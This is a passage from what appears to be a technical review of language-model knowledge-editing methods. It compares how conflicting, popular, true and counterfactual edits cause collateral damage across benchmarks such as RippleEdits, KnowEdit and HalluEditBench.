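As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Editing, which uses MEMIT to write three objects at once, instead of one, for the same subject and relation. It cut distortion by about two-thirds in the EASY split and four-fifths in the HARD split, which is a big improvement but does not fully restore the model. Its near-zero Ignore Rate means that almost all the other correct answers became at least as probable as before, which is unsurprising because the editor had just written those answers in. The method also needs a list of correct answers in advance, and in the HARD split it lowered the edits' success rate from 99.72% to 80.34%.

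### Removing the old edit before making the new one

Another option is to remove the old edit from the weights. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores each edit's weight change alongside a knowledge graph, a database of subject, relation and object triples. When a new edit gives a different object for a subject and relation already in the graph, the system subtracts the old weight change before making the new edit. For relations that work in both directions, such as marriage, it also writes the reversed fact so that it can catch conflicts in that direction.

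The motive for these experiments is residue, which is what remains of earlier answers after the same fact is edited repeatedly. Zhang, Xi and colleagues cite ConflictEdit for this problem, and its coverage results indicate how large the residue is. In GPT-J, ROME removed 94% of the intermediate answer's probability and MEMIT removed 89%, leaving little residue. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT removed only 32%.

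Subtracting an edit's weight change reverses the edit exactly if it was the latest one. If other edits followed, they were computed for a model that still contained it, so removing it may disturb them. The paper's claim that rollback eliminates earlier edits perfectly is therefore true of the stored weight change but not necessarily of the model's behaviour.

The researchers rewrote each fact two or three times with different answers, to imitate several users who disagree. The table shows locality in percent. The one-edit column comes from a separate experiment on facts about American politicians.

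| Method and model | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 98.2 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7 | 42.1 | 32.8 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT, GPT-J | 94.7 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| ROME, Qwen2 7B | 98.2 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2 7B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT, Qwen2 7B | 95.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

ROME's fall from 98.2% to 4.0% does not prove that contradicting edits are destructive, because the two columns aren't comparable. The first reports single edits, while the multi-user test applied edits in sequence. Under OneEdit, locality rises from one edit to two, which would make no sense if the only difference were an extra edit. The comparison between two and three edits is fairer, but it also increases the total number of edits by half. A control would make the same number of edits to different facts.

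Rollback clearly helped in GPT-J, where MEMIT kept 42.1% of unrelated answers without it and 98.9% with it. Leaving old edits in place therefore did damage, but this result can't show that contradiction was the cause, because rollback also leaves the model with fewer edits. In Qwen2, a newer model, MEMIT wrote three incompatible versions of each fact and still left 99.8% of unrelated answers unchanged, which counts against any general rule. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper's table of single edits gives identical averages for both models under ROME and MEMIT, although the scores behind them differ.

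### Two answers in the same batch

Edits can also conflict without one coming before the other. *CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies organisations that want to edit a shared model without revealing their edits. Each organisation edits its own copy, and a server combines the weight changes so that the result closely matches one large MEMIT batch. Two organisations may make edits that give different answers to the same question.

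The researchers took 5,000 edits from a version of CounterFact and had GPT-3.5 write a contradicting edit for each. For example, one original edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the contradicting edit changes it to Spanish. They compared a model that received only the original edits with one that received both sets. The table gives GPT-J's scores on the original edits, in percent.

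| Measure | Original edits only | Original and rival edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer is the most probable | 91.96 | 48.84 |
| New answer beats the old one | 99.20 | 91.18 |
| Neighbours: correct answer is the most probable | 5.32 | 5.33 |
| Neighbours: correct answer beats the new one | 57.09 | 60.59 |

The share of original edits that gave the most probable answer fell by almost half, about what one would expect if English and Spanish were equally likely to be the more probable answer. Both were still usually more probable than French, so the more lenient score barely fell. Accuracy on the neighbours was already too low on the strict measure to fall much, but on the lenient measure it rose, except in GPT-2 XL, where it fell by only one point. By contrast, the original 5,000 edits, which did not conflict with one another in this way, had already lowered the lenient score for GPT-J's neighbours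 from about 83% to 57%.

MEMIT's algebra explains why. At each layer, MEMIT chooses new weights W′ that minimise the squared error over stored facts and edits. Two rival edits have the same subject and therefore the same key, k, but different target values, m₁ and m₂. Together they contribute

‖W′k − m₁‖² + ‖W′k − m₂‖² = 2‖W′k − m̄‖² + ½‖m₁ − m₂‖²

where m̄ is the midpoint of m₁ and m₂. The last term doesn't depend on W′, so MEMIT makes exactly the change it would make for one edit aimed at the midpoint and counted twice. Suppose the old value is (0, 0) and the targets are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each target alone requires a change of size 4, but the midpoint, (2, 2), requires one of only about 2.8. The midpoint is never further from the old value than the more distant target. A contradiction in a batch can therefore ruin both edits without requiring a larger change to the layer, although the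 double weight makes MEMIT fit the midpoint more closely at the expense of other facts.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a way to resolve conflicts. The server picks one of the rival edits, for example the one that arrived first, and the organisation that submitted it adds edits about related facts to reinforce it. Across 1,000 conflicting pairs, the chosen answer won 37% of the time before this step and 77.6% afterwards. The paper's remark that the probability of unrelated knowledge "remains unchanged" is based on one question about the use of the software tool fpart. It compares the model before and after the conflict was resolved, so it doesn't show how the conflict itself affected other facts. The comparison with 5,000 rival edits is much better evidence of that effect.

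### Edits that share a subject but agree

The midpoint formula needs only one key and two target values, whether or not the two edits contradict each other. Changing a basketball player's team and then his citizenship meets that condition. If shared keys cause the interference, these compatible edits should interfere too.

In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Fewer edits succeeded as the number per subject rose, while perplexity and scores on neighbours stayed the same. CounterFact averages only 1.1 edits per subject, which leaves too few suitable subjects for larger tests, so the researchers built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 edits each.

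On this benchmark, they compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, using six methods and three models and repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The performance of fine-tuning, MEND and a method that alters individual neurons hardly changed, but these methods were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

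The researchers then varied only whether the last edit in a sequence had the same subject as the first. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched, so later edits were damaging earlier ones. The keys for two facts about one subject pointed in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity was close to 1).

This is close to the control that ConflictEdit lacked. Both conditions use the same method and number of edits, and neither contains a deliberate contradiction, yet the earlier edit is still damaged when the subjects match. An edit about Shakespeare can damage a tied fact about Shakespeare in the same way, so shared keys can account for much of the Tied Fact Damage under ROME and MEMIT. Contradiction might add to it, but testing this would require contradicting and compatible edits to the same subjects, scored on the same third facts. Shared subjects don't explain the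 losses under fine-tuning. General damage is the likelier cause there, since even a single fine-tuning edit left fewer than 1% of GPT-J's unrelated answers unchanged in the OneEdit experiments.

Interference from shared keys can also spread well beyond one subject. *BetaEdit* (2026) presents a method that protects earlier edits while making new ones. The method usually takes its keys from the subject's name. When it took them from the last word of the prompt instead, only 54.7% of edits to Llama 3 worked after 300 had been made, and the model was effectively corrupted by 2,000. With keys from the subject's name, the model could withstand 10,000 edits. The edits came from CounterFact, where nearly every edit has its own subject, so contradiction between edits can't explain the difference. Prompts about different subjects often end in the same words, which probably gives their edits similar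 keys, although the last word may be a worse place to edit for other reasons too.

Compatible edits have the advantage that an editor can combine them. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) computes a single value for all the facts in a batch that share a subject, such as a player's team and his citizenship, instead of a separate value for each. With batches of five, this raised the success rate from 46% to 98%. The method can't work for contradicting edits, because no value can make English and Spanish each the most probable answer to the same question about Darrieux's mother tongue.

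## Comparisons of well-connected and obscure entities in pretrained models

When Takahashi and colleagues deleted facts from models of an artificial world, deletions from hubs did more damage, probably because hubs had more facts to lose. Researchers who study pretrained models make two claims about popularity that are easy to confuse but logically independent. One is that editing a popular fact does more harm to other facts. The other is that popular facts are more likely to be damaged when a developer edits something else.

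Zhang and colleagues tested both claims on four recent models: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They found consistent evidence that popular facts are more vulnerable. They found much weaker evidence that editing popular facts does more harm, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

### What counts as popular?

The tests use FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts. To build it, the researchers started from a few reliable facts, such as that Mojang Studios developed *Minecraft*, and had a DeepSeek model propose new facts about each entity they reached. They kept only facts they could verify against Wikidata and dropped relations that can have several right answers, such as a person's children, so a changed answer should be wrong.

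A fact counts as popular if its object has a high in-degree, meaning that many facts have that same object. The data card for *FACTPROP* gives Apple the company an in-degree of 467 and apple the fruit an in-degree of 4. The maximum is about 17,000, so a single entity, apparently the United States, is the answer to about 5% of the 357,205 facts that the count covers. (The remaining facts run in the reverse direction, and the count leaves them out.)

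In-degree correlates only weakly with fame, as measured by Wikipedia page views (rank correlation 0.24). A fact counts as popular here if its answer is common in the graph, even if its subject is obscure, as in "This small software firm is based in the United States."

### Popular facts flip more often

In each test, the researchers used LoRA to replace a true object with a plausible false one, then measured how often facts one to five links away flipped. Overall, 38% of these facts flipped in Qwen3.5-2B, 52% in Qwen3.5-9B, 34% in Qwen3.6-27B and 21% in Gemma. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, even when the edited fact was itself rare.

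This seems odd, because models usually recall popular facts more accurately. One possible explanation is that a model can get a fact right without having learned it, if the correct answer is also the model's default answer. Suppose researchers ask a model for the home countries of 1,000 companies, half of them American. The model has learned 40% of the answers in each half and outputs "the United States" for the rest. It then gets all 500 American companies right, 300 of them by default, but only 200 of the others. If an update only changed the default answer to Canada, 60% of the correct answers about American companies would become wrong, but none of the correct answers about other companies would.

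The flip rate includes every fact that the model answered correctly before the update, so it counts lucky guesses together with stored facts. Asking the same questions about invented companies would show how often the model guesses.

Popularity may also reflect the type of relation. An entity can appear in thousands of facts through a relation such as country, but a city is rarely the capital of more than one place. Comparing popular and rare facts therefore partly means comparing country questions with other questions, which may be easier or harder to disturb. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relation frequency could contribute and call for tests that control for it. The full graph is now public in the *FACTPROP* release, so other researchers could compare popular and rare answers within one relation.

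### Do edits to popular facts spread more damage?

The evidence for this claim is clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, where updates to popular facts caused higher flip rates than updates to rare ones. In the other three models, the results varied from one distance to the next. The comparison also excludes facts one link away from rare sources because there were too few of them.

A later experiment on Qwen3.5-9B had different results. It mainly tested ways to prevent damage, but it also included ten unprotected updates at each level of popularity. The table shows the flip rates for these unprotected updates in percent.

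| Edited fact | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90.9 | 85.9 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| Average | 92.9 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Rare | 100.0 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 85.1 |

Updates to rare facts did the most damage here, in the same model that had provided the best evidence for the opposite. The 100% figure probably comes from only a few facts, but the order is the same without the first column, with averages of about 78% for popular facts, 73% for average ones and 81% for rare ones. Ten facts per group are too few to show that rare facts are more dangerous to edit, but the result makes it hard to accept that popular facts are more dangerous.

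Other studies don't settle the question because they define popularity differently or change the model in different ways. Cohen and colleagues found that models kept existing answers better after edits to popular subjects, but Zhang and colleagues measure the popularity of the object. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which fine-tuning on popular or well-established knowledge improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning on unpopular or unknown facts could reduce it. But training a model on popular facts it has already learned is very different from overwriting them.

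All the updates in FACTPROP are false, so the experiments also can't show whether correcting a popular fact would do as much harm as falsifying it. The paper doesn't report how many updates succeeded at each level of popularity. The researchers describe calculating flip rates for successful updates alone, but don't publish them. If updates to popular facts failed more often, or needed more training to succeed, a comparison over all attempts could mislead in either direction.

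### Similar names and shifted attention

A model might confuse Apple Inc. with Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, only because their names look alike. To see how much of the damage such confusion explains, Zhang and colleagues scored how similar the spelling of the edited entity was to that of each tested entity, across about 139,000 pairs. Pairs with very similar names flipped 64% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with dissimilar names. But fewer than 1% of pairs had such similar names, and the overall correlation between similarity and flipping was 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

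Spelling therefore explains very little of the damage, but the control doesn't rule out other kinds of similarity. Two companies with completely different names can still have similar vectors inside the model, and two questions about countries resemble each other whichever entities they mention.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism by measuring the model's attention to the entity named in a question, relative to the name's share of the question, and how much an update changes this ratio. For facts one link away in Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was 0.421 after updates to popular facts and 0.187 after updates to rare ones. The gap was in the same direction but smaller in Qwen3.5-2B (0.956 against 0.851) and Gemma (0.139 against 0.102).

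The pattern did not hold two links away in Qwen3.5-2B, where updates to rare facts changed attention more (0.754 against 0.476). Some change in attention is to be expected, because LoRA trained only matrices inside the attention layers, including those that help determine where the model attends. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the measurements as a diagnostic and don't claim to have found a general cause.

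### How much of the damage was general?

If damage spreads along connections between facts, it should fade with distance. In the unprotected updates to Qwen3.5-9B, it faded rather slowly, from 94% at one link to 75% at five links.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on batches of 100 false facts from CounterFact, then tested them on facts that shared no entity with the updates. In Qwen3.5-9B, 89.9% of these facts flipped, almost the same share as for facts one link away in the graph experiment, and in Gemma 76.5% flipped. Damage on this scale looks like a general loss of factual recall.

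Zhang and colleagues asked every updated model 50 unrelated questions, which should have detected such a loss. The paper's appendix explains where the questions came from but gives no scores. It is also unclear why 52% of tested facts flipped in Qwen3.5-9B across the main experiments, when about 80% flipped in the unprotected updates of the later experiment.

Fine-tuning can do less damage than this. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B thousands of facts it did not know, and the model's accuracy on facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. They also found that a model learned only about 1% of the new facts when training changed only its attention layers. Zhang and colleagues changed only attention layers, so each update may have had to distort them heavily before the model learned the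 false fact. This is a guess, and repeating the updates with LoRA on the feed-forward layers would test it.

Popular and rare facts were tested in the same damaged models, so general damage doesn't undermine the finding that popular facts flip more often. But it does change what the finding means, because popular facts may be among the first to fail when a model deteriorates, whether or not they are connected to the edited fact.

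### Protecting popular facts as a causal test

Zhang and colleagues also tried holding some facts steady during an update. Their method, PopAnchor, adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to a small set of questions, called anchors, whose answers are popular entities. Training minimises

L = L_CE + λ × Σ KL(P_clean(· | x) ‖ P_edited(· | x))

where L_CE is the usual training error on the update and the sum runs over the anchor questions x. P_clean and P_edited are the probabilities that the original and updated models assign to possible answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities has moved from the first, and is zero if nothing has changed. The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1.

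This is the closest the study comes to a causal test. If popular facts rely on parts of the model that many other facts also use, holding them steady should protect more knowledge than holding other facts steady. The table shows flip rates, in percent, for sets of 100 anchors (the facts held steady) chosen in different ways. In the CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF tests, "similar" anchors are those closest in meaning to the updates. MQuAKE-CF is a benchmark of false edits designed for multi-step questions.

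| Test and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | not tested | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors did best in every row, which is evidence that something about them matters. That may not be popularity itself, because protection doesn't rise steadily with popularity. In the FACTPROP test, the random anchors, which came from a pool without hubs, protected less than the rare ones despite being more popular on average. Popular anchors may instead help because they cover particular relations, such as country.

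In the last row, random anchors nearly quadrupled Gemma's flip rate, although their only purpose was to stop the model from changing. This suggests that results may vary a lot between runs, and the paper gives no measure of that variation.

Popular anchors might also restrict the whole update more. If an update disturbs popular answers more, the penalty is larger, and the model may learn the new fact less well. The paper doesn't report success rates for each set of anchors, which would show whether this happened. Either way, the test varies which facts the training protects, not which facts it edits, so it can't show that editing popular facts is more harmful.

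Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty and got strong protection without selecting popular facts. They first trained a model briefly on questions it could already answer, then penalised later changes to its output on the training examples themselves. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 and barely slowed the learning of new ones. The models and updates differ too much for a direct comparison with PopAnchor, but popularity is not essential to this kind of protection.

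### Overlap as a rival explanation

Kaplan and colleagues attribute forgetting to an overlap between the model's internal representations of new and old subjects. To test this, they taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned the countries of both kinds of places perfectly.

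With a million realistic names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points, even after a million new facts. The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of the realistic names with random ones and taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name. Before training, they had measured how similar each kind of name was, inside the model, to real cities.

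| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Damage rose with similarity, although the number of facts and the training procedure stayed the same. The places did not exist, so none of these facts contradicted anything, which means a large loss does not require a contradiction. The experiment can't fully separate meaning from spelling, because the realistic names share word-pieces with real cities. But overlap also occurs between names that don't look alike. In the paper's example, a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece starts to get the country of Milan wrong. Zhang and colleagues' control for spelling would miss such a case.

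In the theory behind the experiment, as in the algebra of ROME, a new fact shifts the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their subjects' keys. After many new facts, the probability of forgetting an old one is approximately

g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a function that falls as its input rises. Here, m is the old answer's margin, or how far its score exceeded that of the next-best answer before training. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and each new one, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Halving the margin has the same effect as quadrupling S, so a weakly held fact needs much less interference to flip.

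Popular facts may be vulnerable because they include more lucky guesses, which would have small margins, or because their subjects overlap more with the edited subject. Zhang and colleagues measured neither the margins nor the overlap. Comparing popular and rare facts with equal margins and equal overlap would show whether popularity itself adds to the vulnerability.

A small experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found no clear effect of popularity on forgetting. They used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B the official codes for 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology. The model already knew 43 codes, about half of which were in the training set. Over 20 rounds of training, it got 24 of the 43 wrong at least once. None of three measures of popularity significantly predicted which ones. If anything, the model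 seemed better at retaining codes that appear often in the medical literature, but 43 codes are too few to be confident of that.

The updates in this experiment were all true, so training on true facts can also damage what a model knows. The experiment is a weaker test of connectedness, because each code belongs to a single term and can appear often in text without being the answer to many questions.

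### Which facts about the edited subject are lost?

In their 2025 experiments with ROME, Takahashi and colleagues asked the narrower question of which facts are vulnerable to edits, though they used models trained on artificial worlds, not pretrained models. Edits mainly damaged other facts about the same subject, so the researchers compared the facts that went wrong with those that survived. They repeated their 2024 test of subject degree, with similar results, and also tested three properties of these facts.

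- **Relation similarity.** Facts were more likely to go wrong if their relation had a similar vector to the edited one. This held in all six models, with average similarities of 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for surviving ones in the clearest case.
- **Object density.** The researchers expected facts to be more fragile if their answers lay in a crowded region, where a small shift could turn one answer into another. Damaged facts did have denser surroundings in five models, but mostly by tiny margins, and the sixth showed the reverse.
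- **Distortion.** This is how far the model's final vector for a fact moved, divided by how far the subject's vector moved. It was higher for damaged facts in all six models.

The result for distortion is less informative than it looks. For any one edit, the subject's vector moves by the same amount for every fact, so higher distortion only means that the fact's final vector moved further. We would expect the model to get such facts wrong more often. Measuring distortion also requires the edited model, so developers can't use it to predict damage before making an edit.

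Object density is the nearest equivalent to popularity in FACTPROP, which calculates it from the final vectors of all the facts. Facts with the same answer should have similar final vectors, so a popular answer would usually lie in a dense region. The weak result suggests that a common answer does not make a fact much more fragile under ROME, at least in these small models.

The relation-similarity result supports the worry about FACTPROP, since relation type could also affect which facts flip there. But in the artificial worlds, facts about other subjects were almost perfectly preserved, even when they had exactly the same relation as the edited fact. So relation type could explain flips several links away only if fine-tuning spreads damage more widely than ROME did.

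### Popular facts are harder to overwrite

Popularity also affects whether an edit holds. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited facts from CounterFact in Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT. They measured popularity in three ways, by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between subject and object.

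Edits to popular facts worked well on the original prompt, but success fell sharply on reworded prompts. For the most popular facts, ROME's success on reworded prompts was about 14% below average when popularity was measured by page views, 21% by links and 9% by paths. For MEMIT, the gaps were 11%, 13% and 7%. The models also recalled popular facts somewhat better before editing, which suggests that these facts are more entrenched.

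Old answers can return even after a successful edit. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful edits with MEMIT, then had GPT-4 chat with each edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to the original answer.

These comparisons don't measure collateral damage, and their implications for it are unclear. An entrenched fact may need a larger weight change, which could harm more of the model. But an edit that fails when someone rewords the question has changed the model's behaviour only narrowly, so it might leave more of the surrounding knowledge intact. Measuring both the size of the weight change and the flip rate for the same edits would show which effect is stronger.

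The same experiments raise a problem for tests that treat every false edit as a contradiction. The entities in CounterFact are less popular than those in ordinary question-answering datasets, and Llama 2 7B gave the original answer to only 32% of CounterFact prompts. Including worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57%. Many CounterFact edits may therefore replace an answer the model could not produce.

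## Benchmark comparisons of true updates and counterfactual edits

A CounterFact edit is false even when the model never learned the answer that the edit replaces. Researchers test editing methods mostly on false edits, although developers mainly want to make true ones. A few benchmarks contain true updates, and their scores offer some evidence on whether false edits do more damage. But the true and false facts in these benchmarks also differ in many ways other than truth.

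### Why researchers install falsehoods

Researchers use false facts largely because models already know many of the true ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that an unedited Llama 2 7B scored 47% on a set of facts added to Wikidata after July 2022. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.00% before editing on a set of false Wikidata facts.

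Researchers can also avoid the problem by leaving out true facts that a model already knows. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) uses real changes to Wikidata but excludes every question that any of its three models could answer. False facts are still common in new work. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests its method partly on 1,000 false texts, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes CounterFact as a test set alongside real Wikidata changes.

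Results from counterfactual edits are hard to apply to ordinary updates. A false target is usually improbable, and Sun and colleagues found that improbable text causes more spillover, so tests on false facts may exaggerate the harm of a typical true update. Filtering true facts also introduces a bias, because those that remain are probably more obscure than average.

It is also unclear whether zsRE's targets are false. *Fine-tuning Done Right* describes them as counterfactual, but Huang and colleagues report that Llama 2 scored 37% on their version of zsRE before any editing, which is hard to explain if all the targets were false.

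### RippleEdits: one true subset and two false ones

RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, includes both true updates and counterfactual edits. RECENT contains 2,000 true updates from Wikidata triples modified in the 250 days after July 2022, so a model trained earlier should lack them. RANDOM and POPULAR each contain 1,000 counterfactual edits, which replace the object of a real fact with another of the same type. For example, an edit might replace Paris with London as the capital of France. POPULAR uses only subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

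The researchers scored only successful edits, using only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. On the preservation tests, a score of 60% therefore means a flip rate of roughly 40%. The table shows their scores, in percent, averaged over the seven combinations of model and weight-editing method (ROME on four models, MEMIT on two and MEND on one).

| Test | RECENT (true) | RANDOM (false) | POPULAR (false) |
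|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation: other correct answers to the edited question | 99.1 | 18.5 | 99.9 |
| Preservation: other facts about the subject | 58.0 | 39.2 | 26.1 |
| Propagation: logical consequences | 21.1 | 56.7 | 15.6 |
| Propagation: facts about the new object | 36.6 | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Propagation: questions that reach the edit through another subject | 47.4 | 44.8 | 21.6 |
| Propagation: the same edit under another name for the subject | 91.1 | 95.9 | 99.8 |

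The second row is the best evidence here that false edits do more harm than true ones. Models kept 58% of their other facts about a subject after a true edit and 39% after a random false one, and the true edits did better in all seven combinations. However, models propagated random false edits better, drawing their logical consequences far more often than those of true edits.

Weight changes may not explain all of the gap in preservation. Cohen and colleagues also tested in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and begins the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With this method, GPT-NeoX kept 81% of other facts about the subject in RECENT and 62% in RANDOM, and LLaMA kept 78% and 70%. GPT-3, however, kept more in RANDOM (100%) than in RECENT (73%). Perhaps the answers to the questions in RANDOM were easier to disturb, or a false premise led models to change their answers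 about related facts.

Edits in the RECENT subset add information that the model probably lacks, whereas those in the RANDOM subset are meant to overwrite existing information. The entities in RECENT also appear in more Wikidata triples, with averages of 32 for subjects and 192 for objects, compared with 13 and 46 in RANDOM.

### Does RippleEdits show that popular subjects are safer?

The edits in RANDOM and POPULAR are all false, so comparing the two sets isolates the effect of popularity better than comparing either with RECENT isolates the effect of truth. Cohen and colleagues found from this comparison that models kept existing answers better after edits to popular entities but made fewer of the changes that should follow from the edit.

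The evidence strongly supports the part about propagation. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for RANDOM and 5.5% for POPULAR, though the errors here are missed ripple effects rather than damage.

The claim about retention depends on the first row of the table, the test with questions about Prince's existing siblings. That test averaged only about half a question per edit, even before the researchers removed questions that the model couldn't answer. Any of the remaining correct answers also counts, so the model has more ways to pass when the subject has many siblings or awards.

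Models kept 26% of other facts about the subject after edits to popular subjects and 39% after edits to random ones, based on four to eight questions per edit. The score was lower for popular subjects in six of the seven combinations and about equal in the other. In-context editing produced no such drop in GPT-NeoX or LLaMA, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

RippleEdits therefore gives some reason to think that weight edits to popular subjects destroy a larger share of the model's knowledge of those subjects. It can't show whether they also damage more facts about other subjects. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They note that editing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but they do not check for such effects.

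### The same methods on recent and false facts

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduces KnowEdit, a benchmark that reuses RippleEdits' recent facts and its false facts about popular subjects. KnowEdit also includes WikiBio, in which each edit replaces an inaccurate sentence in a machine-written biography with a true one from Wikipedia. The paper applies the same methods to Llama 2 7B Chat on every dataset.

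The table gives locality (in percent) and fluency for the methods that change weights. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, and lower scores mean more repetition. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. FT-L and FT-M fine-tune a single feed-forward layer, but FT-M's training objective is closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Locality, recent (true) | Locality, WikiBio (true) | Locality, popular (false) | Fluency, recent (true) | Fluency, popular (false) |
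|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.8 | 62.7 | 52.0 | 579.7 | 584.0 |
| MEMIT | 52.2 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 573.9 | 576.0 |
| MEND | 94.8 | 69.5 | 94.4 | 557.1 | 555.7 |
| AdaLoRA | 56.4 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 579.6 | 580.3 |
| FT-L | 43.7 | 79.9 | 50.5 | 529.2 | 528.3 |
| FT-M | 64.3 | 93.4 | 76.8 | 574.3 | 575.6 |

ROME and MEMIT had slightly better locality with true recent facts than with false ones, by 3 and 6 points respectively. The three fine-tuning methods had better locality with false facts, by 7 to 14 points. MEND's scores were almost identical for both. Fluency differed by less than 1% for every method. If falsehood were a major cause of damage, its effect should not depend so heavily on the method.

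Failed edits might explain the result for FT-L, which succeeded on 56% of the recent facts and 45% of the false ones, but they can't explain the results for AdaLoRA and FT-M, which succeeded every time on both. The small gaps for ROME and MEMIT are weak evidence, partly because the researchers revised these scores after fixing software bugs.

The WikiBio results show how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to truth. FT-M's locality differed by 29 points between WikiBio and the recent facts, though both sets are true, and by 12 points between the recent and false facts. For ROME, the differences were 8 and 3 points. Answer length may affect the scores, since a WikiBio edit replaces a whole sentence and a Wikidata edit replaces only an object. The questions used to test locality may also affect them.

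KnowEdit's gap for ROME is also much smaller than the one in RippleEdits, where models kept 58% of other facts about the subject after recent edits and 26% after popular ones. The scoring may explain the difference, because KnowEdit combines both tests of preservation and counts any unchanged answer as preserved, even a wrong one. In-context editing changes no weights but scored only 33% for recent facts and 32% for false ones on this measure, so a low locality score doesn't always mean that the model has lost stored knowledge.

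True edits can also do wider damage. After five edits from the recent set, most methods kept scores on six general benchmarks within a point of their starting values. The exception was FT-L, which lowered the score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 45.4% to 34.6%. The researchers report no matching run with false facts. They also made up to 1,000 edits in a row from three datasets and found similar declines on each, but they mixed true and false edits in the same models.

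### Correcting errors that the model makes

Real corrections start from something the model gets wrong, unlike the edits in most benchmarks. Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from such errors. They collected 143,557 Wikidata triples in nine domains, removed questions with several correct answers, and tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the rest. Each model made more than 12,000 errors, and they sampled about 2,000 of these per model.

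In the paper's example, an edit changes a model's answer for OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. The locality test then checks whether the edit also changed the model's answer about an unrelated attribute of the same subject, such as OpenAI's chief executive.

The table ranks seven methods by overall locality in the two models for which Huang and colleagues state the order. GRACE stores edits in a separate codebook and uses it to alter a layer's output when a question resembles an edited one.

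| Method | Changes or adds trained weights? | Rank in Llama 2 7B | Rank in Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| In-context editing | No | 3 | 2 |
| FT-L | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| ROME | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| MEMIT | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| GRACE | No | 7 | 3 |

In Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing scored below 40%. FT-M reached about 80% in Mistral, and in-context editing about 60% in Llama 3. Results also varied by topic. For questions about businesses, FT-L kept around 60% of answers in Llama 2 but almost none in Mistral.

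True corrections can therefore have large side effects. But HalluEditBench has no false edits to the same subjects, so we can't tell from these scores whether false edits would have done more damage. Like KnowEdit's locality scores, the scores may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge by counting changes to answers that were already wrong.

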